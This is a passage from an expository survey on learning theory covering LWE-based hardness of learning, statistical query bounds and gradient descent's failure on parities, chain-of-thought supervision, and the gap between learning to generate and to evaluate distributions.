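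The tables also overcome an obstacle that Klivans and Sherstov pointed out. Regev's decryption function includes the parity of n bits as a special case, and no polynomial-size DNF formula can compute that parity, so decryption without the tables couldn't be used to show that such formulas are hard to learn. But a junta on log N bits is a DNF formula with at most N terms. Vardi's theorem is apparently the first to derive the hardness of improperly learning polynomial-size DNF formulas from LWE.

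Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had already shown in 2010 that juntas on O(log N) bits are hard to learn, but under assumptions that cryptographers have studied less. No one has yet derived a similar result for uniformly random inputs from LWE or lattice problems. The 1993 proposal that combines a parity and a majority is a junta on 2 log n bits with uniformly random inputs, so its hardness is still a separate assumption.

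## Why does gradient descent fail on parities that algebra solves?

Gaussian elimination recovers a 100-bit parity function from slightly more than 100 correctly labelled examples. A neural network trained in the usual way on a billion such examples would almost certainly still do no better than chance. Training relies on averages over many examples, and for parity functions these averages are nearly the same whichever bits determine the labels.

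### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defined a model in which the learner sees only averages over examples, which it obtains through statistical queries. Each query consists of a yes-or-no question about a labelled example and a tolerance τ, and the reply is the probability of a yes, to within τ. For instance, the learner might ask how often the label equals the first bit. If the true figure is 50% and τ is 0.01, any reply from 49% to 51% is valid. An efficient learner can make only polynomially many queries, and 1/τ must also be polynomial. Anyone who has examples can answer a query by averaging over roughly 1/τ² of them.

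Kearns wanted a general way to make learners tolerate noise. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the correlation of two functions is the average of their product. The reply to any statistical query is then the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the labels and the correlation of the labels with some fixed function of the input. Flipping each label with probability 10% multiplies this correlation by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so a learner that measures a correlation of 0.4 on noisy data can infer that the true value is 0.5. This correction turns every efficient statistical query learner into an efficient learner from noisy examples. Kearns found that statistical queries were enough for practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable, with the notable exception of parity functions.

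### What one query can rule out

If we write the input bits as +1 and −1 too, the parity function for a set S is the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x). For any two different sets S and T, some position belongs to only one of them. Flipping the bit at that position changes the sign of χ_S(x)·χ_T(x), so this product is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Distinct parities therefore have correlation zero.

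It follows that no function can correlate with many parities at once. For any g with values between −1 and 1,

Σ (E[ g(x)·χ_S(x) ])² ≤ E[ g(x)² ] ≤ 1,

where the sum is over all 2ⁿ sets S. This is Pythagoras' theorem in 2ⁿ dimensions, with the parities as perpendicular directions and the correlations as the coordinates of g. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with g larger than τ. For all the others, zero is a valid reply, so a query that gets this reply rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

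With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ parities, so a trillion queries rule out at most two in a trillion of them. By the same inequality, any hypothesis has accuracy above 50.05% for at most a million parities, so no single hypothesis can predict all the remaining ones well. The learner needs about 10²⁴ queries. A smaller tolerance would let each query rule out more parities, but a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ requires averages over about 10³⁰ examples. Either way, the learner does little better than trying every subset.

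This proof needs no cryptographic assumption. It limits only the information the learner receives, so unlimited computing time between queries wouldn't help.

Blum, Furst and colleagues extended the argument to other classes in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994). The statistical query dimension of a class is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value. Learning the class takes at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries of tolerance τ. Conversely, if d is polynomial, weak learning is easy. The learner asks for the target's correlation with each of the d functions. At least one correlation must be noticeable, since otherwise we could add the target to the collection, and d would not be the largest possible size.

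For parities on n bits, d is 2ⁿ. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, explains how the hardness of parities extends to other classes. A decision tree with n nodes can compute the parity of about log n bits, and there are n^(log n) ways to choose those bits, up to a constant in the exponent. So no efficient statistical query learner exists for small decision trees or, by the same argument, for small DNF formulas. By contrast, Vardi's 2026 theorem rules out every efficient learner for juntas and decision trees, but it assumes that no algorithm breaks LWE in 2^(o(n)) steps.

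### From queries to gradients

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a little in the direction that reduces a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. This direction comes from the gradient, which lists how quickly the average loss changes with each weight. Each entry is an average over the data, so approximating it amounts to making a statistical query. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates these averages from a small random batch of examples at each step.

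Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on the target. Let p(x) be the network's output, f the target parity, and ½(p(x) − f(x))² the loss. The gradient entry for a weight w is

E[ p(x)·∂p(x)/∂w ] − E[ f(x)·∂p(x)/∂w ].

Only the second term involves the target, and it is the correlation of f with a fixed function. The squares of this function's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most E[(∂p/∂w)²], so their average is at most 2⁻ⁿ times that. Adding up over all the weights shows that the variance of the gradient, for a randomly chosen parity, is at most

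G² / 2ⁿ,

where G² is the sum of E[(∂p/∂w)²] over the weights.

With n = 100, changing the target typically changes the gradient by at most about 10⁻¹⁵ times G. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which would hide the difference if the gradient's size is comparable to G. With exact arithmetic, sampling noise would hide it instead, unless each step averaged over roughly 10³⁰ examples. The bound applies to every architecture. A larger network may have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially with n to compensate.

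In a 2017 experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n units on random parities of n-bit inputs. About 1.5n units are enough to represent any parity, so the networks had plenty of capacity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n increased, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The task is hard because the relevant bits are unknown. If the target is always the parity of all the bits, a suitably designed recurrent network can learn it.

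### Sparse parities and hidden progress

There are far fewer subsets to search if the label depends on only k of the n bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600. For fixed k, the number of queries divided by τ² must then be at least proportional to nᵏ, by the statistical query bound.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary training comes fairly close to this limit. They tested n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4, using fifteen main network configurations, three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, though it grew more steeply for larger n.

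In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped abruptly. Two results suggest that SGD was not simply searching at random for the right subset. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any later one, but none of a million trials succeeded near the start. The time a run took also depended mostly on its initial weights and very little on which training examples it used.

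Barak and colleagues explained the progress using a single unit that outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the loss is −χ_S(x) times the unit's output, the gradient for weight i is proportional to the average of χ_S(x)·xᵢ over inputs with a positive sum. When bit i belongs to S, xᵢ cancels its copy in χ_S and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. For even k, the smaller parity correlates more strongly with whether the sum is positive, so the gradient is larger in magnitude for the weights on bits in S.

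For n = 51 and k = 4, the gradient entries are about 0.0011 for the four relevant weights and 0.00007 for the others. Averaging over ten million examples gives a sampling error of about 0.0002, which is small enough to distinguish the relevant weights from the others. In general, distinguishing them takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

A second simplified network shows why the loss stays flat. It splits the input into k parts, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of the bits in each part, and multiplies the sums. On average, the weights on irrelevant bits don't change, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. Suppose k = 3, each part has 10,000 bits, and all weights start at 1. Each relevant weight w then grows at rate w², so w = 1/(1 − t). By time 0.9 the relevant weights have grown to 10, but the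 irrelevant bits in each part add noise of about 100, so the network's predictions are still barely better than chance. The relevant weights reach 100 at time 0.99 and then overtake the noise.

In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues saw similar progress by tracking how far the weights had moved from their initial values. When they reused a limited set of examples, the networks often memorised the set first and learned the parity only much later, a delay known as grokking. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires batches of about nᵏ examples and specially chosen initial weights, although the experiments worked without either. In 2024, Yiwen Kou and colleagues matched the statistical query bound for sparse parities using a version of SGD that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry.

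### Trading width for precision

For fixed k, a network needs only a constant number of hidden units to compute a sparse parity once we know the relevant bits. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, showed in October 2026 that finding those bits can take a much wider network. They studied two-layer networks that receive each gradient entry with an error of up to τ. Their measure of size, effective width, counts units only to the extent that they compute different things, so a thousand near-copies of one unit count as one. The effective width needed to detect the target is about

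n^(k−1)·τ²,

up to logarithmic factors.

The trade-off between units and examples depends on s, the number of inputs in the pool that each unit reads. Smaller pools give a stronger signal, of about s^(−(k−1)/2), but the network needs about (n/s)^(k−1) pools to ensure that the right bits end up together in one. Let n = 100 and k = 3, and ignore constants and logarithms. A unit that reads all 100 inputs gets a signal of 0.01, which takes about 10,000 examples to detect. With pools of 10 inputs, the signal is 0.1 and about 100 examples are enough, but the network needs about 100 units. In both cases the number of units times the number of examples is about 10,000, or n².

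The formula applies to a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights. For the ordinary version, Singh and colleagues proved only a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of n. Trading units for examples also assumes that the units hardly change while the network gathers its averages. In experiments with k = 3 and inputs of 5 to 11 bits, the total effective width over all training steps grew roughly as n², as predicted. These are very small problems, and the method for measuring effective width may overestimate it. At 10 bits, wider networks kept fitting the training examples faster, but beyond a certain width they did not learn to predict new ones any faster.

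### Gradients that reveal whole examples

The 2017 theorem concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, but SGD computes gradients on particular examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon pointed out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the theorem therefore doesn't prove that SGD can't learn parities. For a batch of one, the gradient entry for a weight w is (p(x) − f(x))·∂p(x)/∂w. Anyone who knows the input and the network can compute the label f(x) from this entry, and with enough labels they can recover the parity by algebra.

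Abbe and Sandon designed a network in which ordinary SGD updates can carry out Gaussian elimination or any other efficient algorithm, with the weights serving as memory. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call this architecture "extremely unnatural".

Even with larger batches, a learner can reconstruct individual examples if the arithmetic is precise enough. Abbe, Sandon and three co-authors proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) that queries about batches of b examples can simulate any PAC learner if the tolerance is below 1/(2b). The average of b yes-or-no answers is a multiple of 1/b, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes any error below 1/(2b). With batches of 100, a tolerance of 0.004 gives the exact number of yes answers, and a learner can use such counts to reconstruct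 the examples. A query about the whole distribution with the same tolerance reveals almost nothing about a 100-bit parity.

### Where the query bounds mispredict training

The statistical query model allows any error within the tolerance, including one that an adversary picks to hide the target. Random sampling rarely produces such errors. In an example from Barzilai and Shamir, the label is a copy of one of d input bits, and the learner must find out which. The learner can ask for vectors of averages, but an adversary can add an error vector of length up to τ to each answer. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the learner needs at least τ²d/2 queries, which is 5,000 if d is a million and τ = 0.1.

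The task is easy with real examples. The right bit always agrees with the label. After 40 examples, the chance that any of the other 999,999 bits has also always agreed is about one in a million. SGD on a suitable sparsely connected network needs only about log d steps.

Plain SGD can also need more examples than the statistical query bound requires. In a single-index model, the inputs are Gaussian and the output depends on a single weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a query bound of about d^(s/2) examples for d inputs, where s ≥ 2 depends on how the output is computed from the sum, compared with about d^(s−1) for plain SGD. If the sum is z and the output is z²·exp(−z²), then s = 4, so with d = 100 the two figures are 10,000 and a million, ignoring constants. The paper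 also presents a modified gradient method that trains a two-layer network with close to the smaller number, so the difficulty depends on the training procedure as well as the problem.

In February 2026, Barzilai and Shamir proved limits on standard SGD without adding artificial errors. One target is the sine of a weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs, with a weight vector of length √d. Like parity, this function alternates as the sum increases, but it is continuous. While the signal is weak, each step adds a nearly random multiple of a random input to a unit's weights, so those weights follow something like a random walk. A random direction in d dimensions has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the target's direction, and the signal stays weak as long as the correlation is that small.

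They showed that for two-layer networks of polynomial width, once d is large enough, the loss almost certainly stays very close to its initial value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. For d = 1,000,000, that is about 10⁴³ steps. This holds even if the network's units compute sines, so that a single unit could match the target exactly.

The theorem covers training with one example per step, small step sizes and the loss −f(x)·p(x). The general argument behind it also requires that rare, very large updates don't dominate training. Abbe and Sandon's contrived network appears to violate this condition, because some of its gradients vanish during training. It is an open question whether only contrived networks violate it.

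### Hard for which algorithms?

A problem can be hard for statistical queries, for standard gradient descent, or for every efficient algorithm:

| Problem | Statistical queries | Standard gradient descent | Every efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with correct labels | Hard (proved) | Hard in experiments | Easy, by Gaussian elimination |
| Sine of a large weighted sum | Hard (proved) | Hard for two-layer networks (proved) | Easy, by other methods |
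| Parity with noisy labels (LPN) | Hard (proved) | Believed hard | Believed hard |
| Pseudorandom function | Hard if one-way functions exist | Hard if one-way functions exist | Hard if one-way functions exist |

Cryptography needs problems that are hard for every efficient algorithm, and hardness for statistical query learners doesn't guarantee that, even when the labels are noisy. For example, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method efficiently learns noisy parities that depend only on the first log n · log log n bits, although no efficient statistical query learner can.

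Michael Alekhnovich conjectured in 2003 that every algorithm needs n^(Ω(k)) steps to learn sparse parities on k of n bits, even when the noise rate is very low. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this conjecture. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained also learned sparse parities when a constant share of the labels was wrong. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can improve on the networks' n^(O(k)) steps by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

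## Do worked steps in the training data make hard functions learnable?

Any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if the training data include every step of the computation in a suitable form. Researchers call this step-by-step or chain-of-thought supervision. Under end-to-end supervision, the learner sees only the input and the final answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of splitting a hard concept into easily learned steps to Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan's work in the 1980s.

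### A parity two bits at a time

Suppose the label of an eight-bit string is the parity of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7. A worked example also gives the parity of bits 1 and 4 and the parity of bits 6 and 7. For the string 10100110 these are 1 and 0, and adding them modulo 2 gives the answer, 1. Each of the three labels is the parity of two values the learner can already see, so the learner can find each rule by testing pairs.

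For longer parities, worked steps make the search much smaller. Without them, if 32 of 64 bits are relevant, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and a guess with 31 of the 32 bits right predicts the answer no better than chance. The worked version has 31 labels. Each is the parity of two earlier values, and there are at most 94 values to choose from, so each label has at most 4,371 candidate pairs. Forty examples almost certainly rule out all the wrong ones.

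Gradient descent needs worked steps to learn parity efficiently, although Gaussian elimination doesn't. Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind most language models, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. It computes each new value from a weighted average of the earlier ones, with all weights equal at first. If bits are written as +1 and −1, a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1 turns the average of two bits into their product, which is their parity.

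Near zero, φ(t) is about −1 + ct² for a constant c. Squaring the average of all the earlier values gives the product of every pair, and only the right pair's product correlates with the label. The gradient therefore raises the weights of those two values much more than the others. Kim and Suzuki proved that with slightly more than d² examples of d-bit strings, one gradient step is enough to learn all the two-bit parities at once.

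The proof assumes "teacher forcing", which means that during training the network receives the correct earlier steps as input. Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training on 100,000 strings with 32 relevant bits out of 64:

| Labels | Earlier steps used as input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The network's own | No progress |
| Every step | The network's own | Better on the steps, final answer still at chance |
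| Every step | The correct ones | Solved |
| Every step | The network's own, with a filter that blanks later steps until earlier ones are informative | Solved |

Labels on every step weren't enough in the second case because errors in early steps spoiled the later ones.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, proved that transformers with limited memory need far more examples to learn parities when they are trained without worked steps. Their proof covers transformers large enough to represent a parity of k out of n bits, but too small to store about nk bits of information during training. If such a network makes a constant number of passes through the data and is trained only on final answers, it needs a number of examples exponential in k. With worked steps that add one relevant bit at a time, roughly n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.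 Both results are for k slightly smaller than n. In their experiments with 30-bit strings, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with k when the training data had only final answers, and linearly when it included the steps.

### From parities to any efficient computation

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea beyond parities. In the paper's model, a function f reads a string and adds one symbol to the end. After T repetitions, the last symbol is the answer. Language models generate text this way, using the same network at every step.

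If the data show all T symbols, then m worked examples contain mT examples of a single task, predicting the next symbol from the string so far. A learner that can efficiently find an f that fits these examples can learn the whole computation. An f that fits every step reproduces every training chain from start to finish. We can then apply the Occam bound with each chain as one long label, so for a finite class of functions, the number of worked examples needed doesn't grow with T.

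End-to-end learning may need more examples, but the difference is limited. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of worked examples needed doesn't depend on T if f comes from a suitably simple class, even an infinite one. Without the steps, the number can grow at almost any rate from constant to linear in T. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a general way to turn a step-by-step learner into an end-to-end one, even when the source is random. The new learner takes some inputs, tries every possible way of filling in the hidden steps, runs the step-by-step learner on each version, and uses fresh examples to choose among the results. This increases the number of examples by a factor of about T/ε, ignoring constants. But the method is impractical to run, because even 1,000 inputs with 100 hidden bits each give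 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions to try.

A similar result holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from rewards for only the outcome requires at most polynomially more data than learning from rewards for each step, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough. The large advantage of worked steps is therefore in computing time.

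### One neuron, applied repeatedly

*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, October 2026) shows that f can be as simple as a single neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the most recent d bits and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. By repeatedly reading its own output, one such neuron can simulate any circuit of s threshold gates on n inputs, using O(ns + s²) weights and O(s²) steps.

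The neuron uses the same weights at every step. If it computes one gate at step 2 and another at step 5, its weight for the value three places back must equal the circuit's weight between those two gates. Another pair of gates three steps apart might need a different weight, so Magen and colleagues choose steps whose differences are all distinct. For four gates, steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 work, because the six differences are the numbers from 1 to 6. At the unused steps, a large negative weight forces the output to be 0.

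Pseudorandom functions have polynomial-size circuits, so such a neuron can compute them once the inputs are in a fixed format that doesn't depend on the key. An efficient end-to-end learner for these neurons, even an improper one, would then predict pseudorandom functions, which is impossible if one-way functions exist. The 2025 paper by Joshi and colleagues had needed stronger assumptions, such as the hardness of inverting RSA, because its simulation grew exponentially with the circuit's depth.

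Showing the learner the steps makes the same neurons easy to learn. Each step gives a linear inequality on the weights, since the weighted sum must be at least 0 if the next bit is 1 and below 0 otherwise. Linear programming efficiently finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities. Without the steps, the learner doesn't know which bits to put into the inequalities.

More precisely, if one neuron with d weights generates all the chains without errors, on n-bit inputs from any fixed distribution, the learner can PAC learn the final answers in time polynomial in n, d, T, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Its hypothesis is also a single neuron. Magen and colleagues' guarantee also holds under the stricter standard in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), where one wrong step makes the whole output wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs from other distributions, and the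 learned neuron's weights may differ from the original's.

The neuron simulates a circuit, so longer computations require more weights and potentially more examples. Joshi and colleagues (2025) also construct a more elaborate f, resembling the attention mechanism in transformers, for which the number of examples needed depends mainly on the program's length and hardly at all on its running time.

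### Who can supply the steps?

These results imply that valid steps can be infeasible to find. If an efficient algorithm could always fill in the missing steps from the inputs and final answers, linear programming could then learn the function from those steps, and end-to-end learning would be easy. If one-way functions exist, end-to-end learning isn't always easy, so someone who already knows how to compute the function may have to provide the steps.

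The holder of a secret key can do this easily, but the steps may reveal the key. In the toy RSA example, a worked decryption of 13 shows that the key holder multiplies 13, 4, 36 and 31. These are the 1st, 2nd, 8th and 16th powers of 13 modulo 55, so the private key is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 27. One worked example would reveal a full-sized key in the same way, but if RSA is secure, no feasible number of final answers would.

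Magen and colleagues did something similar with a neural network. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 labelled pictures, then recorded the output of every unit in the network on 4,000 other pictures. They used these records and the network's wiring diagram, but not its weights, to train a single repeated neuron that outputs real numbers instead of bits. After about five minutes of training, it agreed with the original network on 99.5% of test images. Both were right on only about 72% of them, so the neuron had also copied most of the network's mistakes.

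Correct steps can still be hard to learn from if they come from more than one source. Training sets for mathematics, for example, often combine solutions written in ordinary language with solutions written as computer programs. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi and colleagues consider two sources that always reach the same answer but use different steps, and that provide examples for different inputs. Each example is labeled with its source, so the learner can train a separate predictor for each source. But each predictor is reliable only on its own source's inputs, and choosing the right predictor for a new input can be hard.

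Even weak learning is provably infeasible in this setting if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. But if the learner can choose which source to ask for steps as training proceeds, an efficient algorithm can reach any desired accuracy, and the number of worked examples it needs from each source doesn't depend on that accuracy.

### Steps that are still too hard

Individual steps also have to be easy enough for the training method. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, tested this with a task called chain-of-parities. The input is a string of L bits X₁, …, X_L, and the model must output pairs of bits Y₁, Z₁, …, Y_L, Z_L. It can choose each Y freely, but each Z must satisfy

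Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + Yᵢ + Xᵢ modulo 2, with Z₀ = 0.

For the input 101, if a model outputs 0, 1 and 1 for the Ys, it must output 1, 0 and 0 for the Zs. With L = 16, a model that uses the correct format but outputs random bits produces a valid output once in 65,536 attempts on average.

Amani and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to imitate 1,024 complete worked examples. They then compared three ways of continuing the training with reinforcement learning. A fully correct output earned a reward of 1, and an incorrect output in the right format earned 0.1.

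- **Standard reinforcement learning** stayed at a reward of 0.1, so the model had learned only the format.
- **R3**, an earlier method, cuts the solutions at many points and trains the model to complete all the resulting fragments, mixed together. It reached a reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.
- **AdaBack**, their own method, reveals the beginning of each solution and lets the model complete it. It reveals less when the model does well on that example and more when it does badly. The model learned the task in under 700 iterations.

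The imitation stage showed the model every step, but most steps are parities of three values, and the model has to learn which three. By the statistical query bound, finding a three-bit parity takes on the order of L² examples, compared with about L for a two-bit parity. AdaBack can make the steps easier. When it reveals everything except the last pair, a guess is right half the time. The model can then learn that either choice of Y is acceptable and that changing Y changes the correct Z. This identifies one of the three relevant values and leaves a two-bit parity to learn. Once the model has learned the last pair, AdaBack can hide the one before it.

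Amani and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is simplified, because the number of examples needed depends on the network and how it is trained. The difficulty is specific to this kind of training. Each Z depends on at most 47 visible bits, so Gaussian elimination could learn the rule for every step from far fewer than 1,024 examples.

AdaBack's advantage was smaller on ordinary mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the same Llama model reached 43.2% accuracy with imitation followed by AdaBack, and 36.7% with imitation followed by standard reinforcement learning. In the same comparison on a model three times as large, AdaBack did slightly worse, with 70.7% against 72.7%. Amani and colleagues found no benefit from AdaBack when a model could solve nearly all the training problems after a short period of standard reinforcement learning.

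## Is it harder to learn to generate data or to compute its probability?

Neither task is always harder. Some distributions are easy to sample, but nobody can efficiently compute the probability of a given outcome. For others, anyone can compute the probabilities, but only the holder of a secret can produce new samples. If one-way functions exist, there are also distributions for which no efficient learner can learn to do either.

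The simplest example of a gap between generating data and computing its probability involves no learning. If G is a public pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, we can sample from its output distribution by running G on a random seed. A program that could compute the probability of any 256-bit string under this distribution could also distinguish G's outputs from random strings, because every output has probability at least 2⁻¹²⁸, while a truly random string is almost certainly not an output and so has probability 0. If G is secure, no efficient program can do this. Without one-way functions, this gap disappears for typical outputs, because the hashing method for distributional inversion also estimates probabilities.

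### Generators and evaluators

So far, distribution learning has meant learning a generator, a circuit that turns random bits into samples whose distribution is close to the unknown distribution D. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) also studied a version in which the learner must output an evaluator, a circuit that takes an outcome and returns its probability. An efficient learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a hypothesis D̂ with KL(D‖D̂) ≤ ε. For comparison, guessing that n-bit outcomes are uniformly random gives a divergence of at most n.

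If one-way functions exist, some distributions are hard to learn, whether the goal is to generate samples or to compute their probabilities. Let fₖ be a pseudorandom function with n-bit outputs, and let Dₖ be the distribution of a random n-bit input x followed by fₖ(x). Suppose n = 128, and a learner takes a million samples and returns a generator within total variation distance 0.1 of Dₖ. A fresh sample from Dₖ almost never repeats one of the million, so about 90% or more of the generator's outputs must be new, correct pairs. If the function were truly random, each new pair would be correct with probability only 2⁻¹²⁸. We could therefore tell fₖ from a random function by querying the function to check the generator's outputs.

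Kearns and colleagues prove that an efficient learner cannot achieve even a divergence of O(log n), although random labels already achieve n. It cannot learn an accurate evaluator either, because the evaluator would have to give the correct label of a new input a much higher probability than a random label. Someone who knows k can easily write down both a generator and an evaluator, so the difficulty lies entirely in learning.

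Much simpler distributions are hard to learn with an evaluator if learning parity with noise is hard. A probabilistic finite automaton can output random bits while tracking the parity of a secret subset of them, and then output that parity, flipped with probability η. An accurate evaluator would reveal this parity for any string x, since x followed by the correct bit is more likely than x followed by the wrong one. A generator outputs a random x with its noisy parity, so running it only gives more examples like the ones the learner already had. Kearns and colleagues did not prove that these automata are hard to learn with a generator.

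### Easy to generate, hard to evaluate

Some classes of distributions are provably learnable with a generator even though computing exact probabilities is intractable. Suppose hidden coin flips feed into OR gates with at most three inputs each, and a sample lists the outputs of all the gates. To find the probability of a sample, we may have to count all the outcomes of the hidden coin flips that produce it. Kearns and colleagues show that computing this probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

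But a learner can reconstruct the circuit. An OR gate outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 0, so a gate with three inputs outputs 0 one time in eight. If two such gates both output 0 one time in 32, they have five distinct inputs between them, so they share one. The learner combines counts like these for small groups of gates to find the entire circuit, except for the names of the hidden inputs. It can then generate samples from exactly the right distribution.

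In another example, the learner imitates a distribution without ever finding out what it is. For N = 21, the squares modulo N that share no factor with N are 1, 4 and 16, and multiplying them by 5 gives the non-squares 5, 20 and 17. The source outputs a random number from the first group with probability r and from the second group otherwise. When N is the product of two large unknown primes, and a suitable non-square replaces 5, telling the two groups apart is believed to be hard, so the learner can't estimate r by counting squares.

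The learner can still generate new samples by storing the old ones, picking one at random and multiplying it by a random square. This multiplication doesn't change whether a sample is a square. For example, modulo 21, multiplying the non-square 17 by the square 4 gives 5, which is also a non-square. The new samples therefore contain squares at the same rate as the stored ones, and with about 10,000 stored samples this rate is within roughly one percentage point of r.

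An evaluator would solve the hard problem of telling squares from non-squares. Anyone can produce samples for r = 1 by squaring random numbers, and an evaluator trained on them would give typical squares a much higher probability than typical non-squares.

Kearns and colleagues conjectured that an efficient learner for this class must store a large sample. In PAC learning, any efficient learner can be converted into one whose hypothesis size grows only with log(1/ε). Moni Naor later proved that for some distributions, the hypothesis size must grow in proportion to 1/ε, whether the hypothesis is a generator or an evaluator.

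### Easy to evaluate, hard to generate

Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996) gives a class of distributions for which an efficient learner can produce an evaluator but not a generator.

Digital signatures give an example where learning to compute probabilities is easy but learning to generate data is hard. The holder of a private key signs messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Let each sample consist of the public key, a random n-bit message and its signature, and suppose that every message has exactly one valid signature. A learner can copy the public key from the first sample. Its evaluator can then return the exact probability, which is 2⁻ⁿ if the key matches and the signature is valid, and 0 otherwise. But a good generator would have to produce valid signatures for new messages, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Replaying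 old samples would not make a good generator, since they cover only a negligible share of the distribution.

The signature scheme has to be chosen carefully. In the toy RSA system with N = 55, the key holder could sign the message 13 by raising it to the secret power 27, which gives 7 modulo 55. But anyone can pick the signature 7 first and cube it to get the message 13. Cubing rearranges the numbers modulo 55, so anyone can produce message-signature pairs with exactly the right distribution without the private key.

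### Generating examples of a function that nobody can learn

The trick of choosing the answer first also refutes a conjecture about learning functions. In 2021, Ryan Sweke and colleagues proved that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable on uniformly random inputs, an efficient learner can also learn to generate labelled examples (x, f(x)) by drawing random inputs and labelling them with its hypothesis. They conjectured the converse, that if an efficient learner can learn to generate the labelled examples, the functions are efficiently learnable too.

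The counterexample in Chen (2026), in *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up*, published in August, uses a one-way permutation g, which is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings. The target depends on a secret string r. An input consists of a string t and a bit b:

- If b = 0, the label is ⟨t, r⟩ modulo 2.
- If b = 1, the label is ⟨s, r⟩ modulo 2, where s is the string with g(s) = t.

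Examples with b = 0 are noiseless parity examples, so Gaussian elimination finds r. Knowing r doesn't help when b = 1. Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could predict ⟨s, r⟩ from g(s) and r noticeably better than chance could invert g. A learner can therefore label half of the inputs perfectly but must guess on the other half, so its accuracy is about 75%.

Generating examples is easy once the learner knows r. Suppose r = 101 and g(011) = 110. The generator picks s = 011, computes the label 1 from s and r, and outputs t = 110 with b = 1 and the label 1. Someone given only t = 110 would first have to find s = 011 to compute the label. Since g is a permutation, t is uniformly random whenever s is, and the generator's distribution is exact. An evaluator for this distribution is impossible, because comparing the probabilities of the two labels would show which is correct.

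Chen states the theorem relative to an oracle that computes g, although anyone with an efficient program for g could run that instead of querying the oracle. A more serious limitation is that no efficient algorithm can compute the target function, even with r, so the learner fails because no good hypothesis exists. RSA decryption is easy to compute with the private key, so it avoids this limitation. But the conjecture requires the inputs to be uniformly random strings, which RSA decryption's inputs are not.

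The counterexample is consistent with Xiao's theorem about distribution learning, because in that theorem the class that is hard to generate can be richer than the class that is hard to learn.

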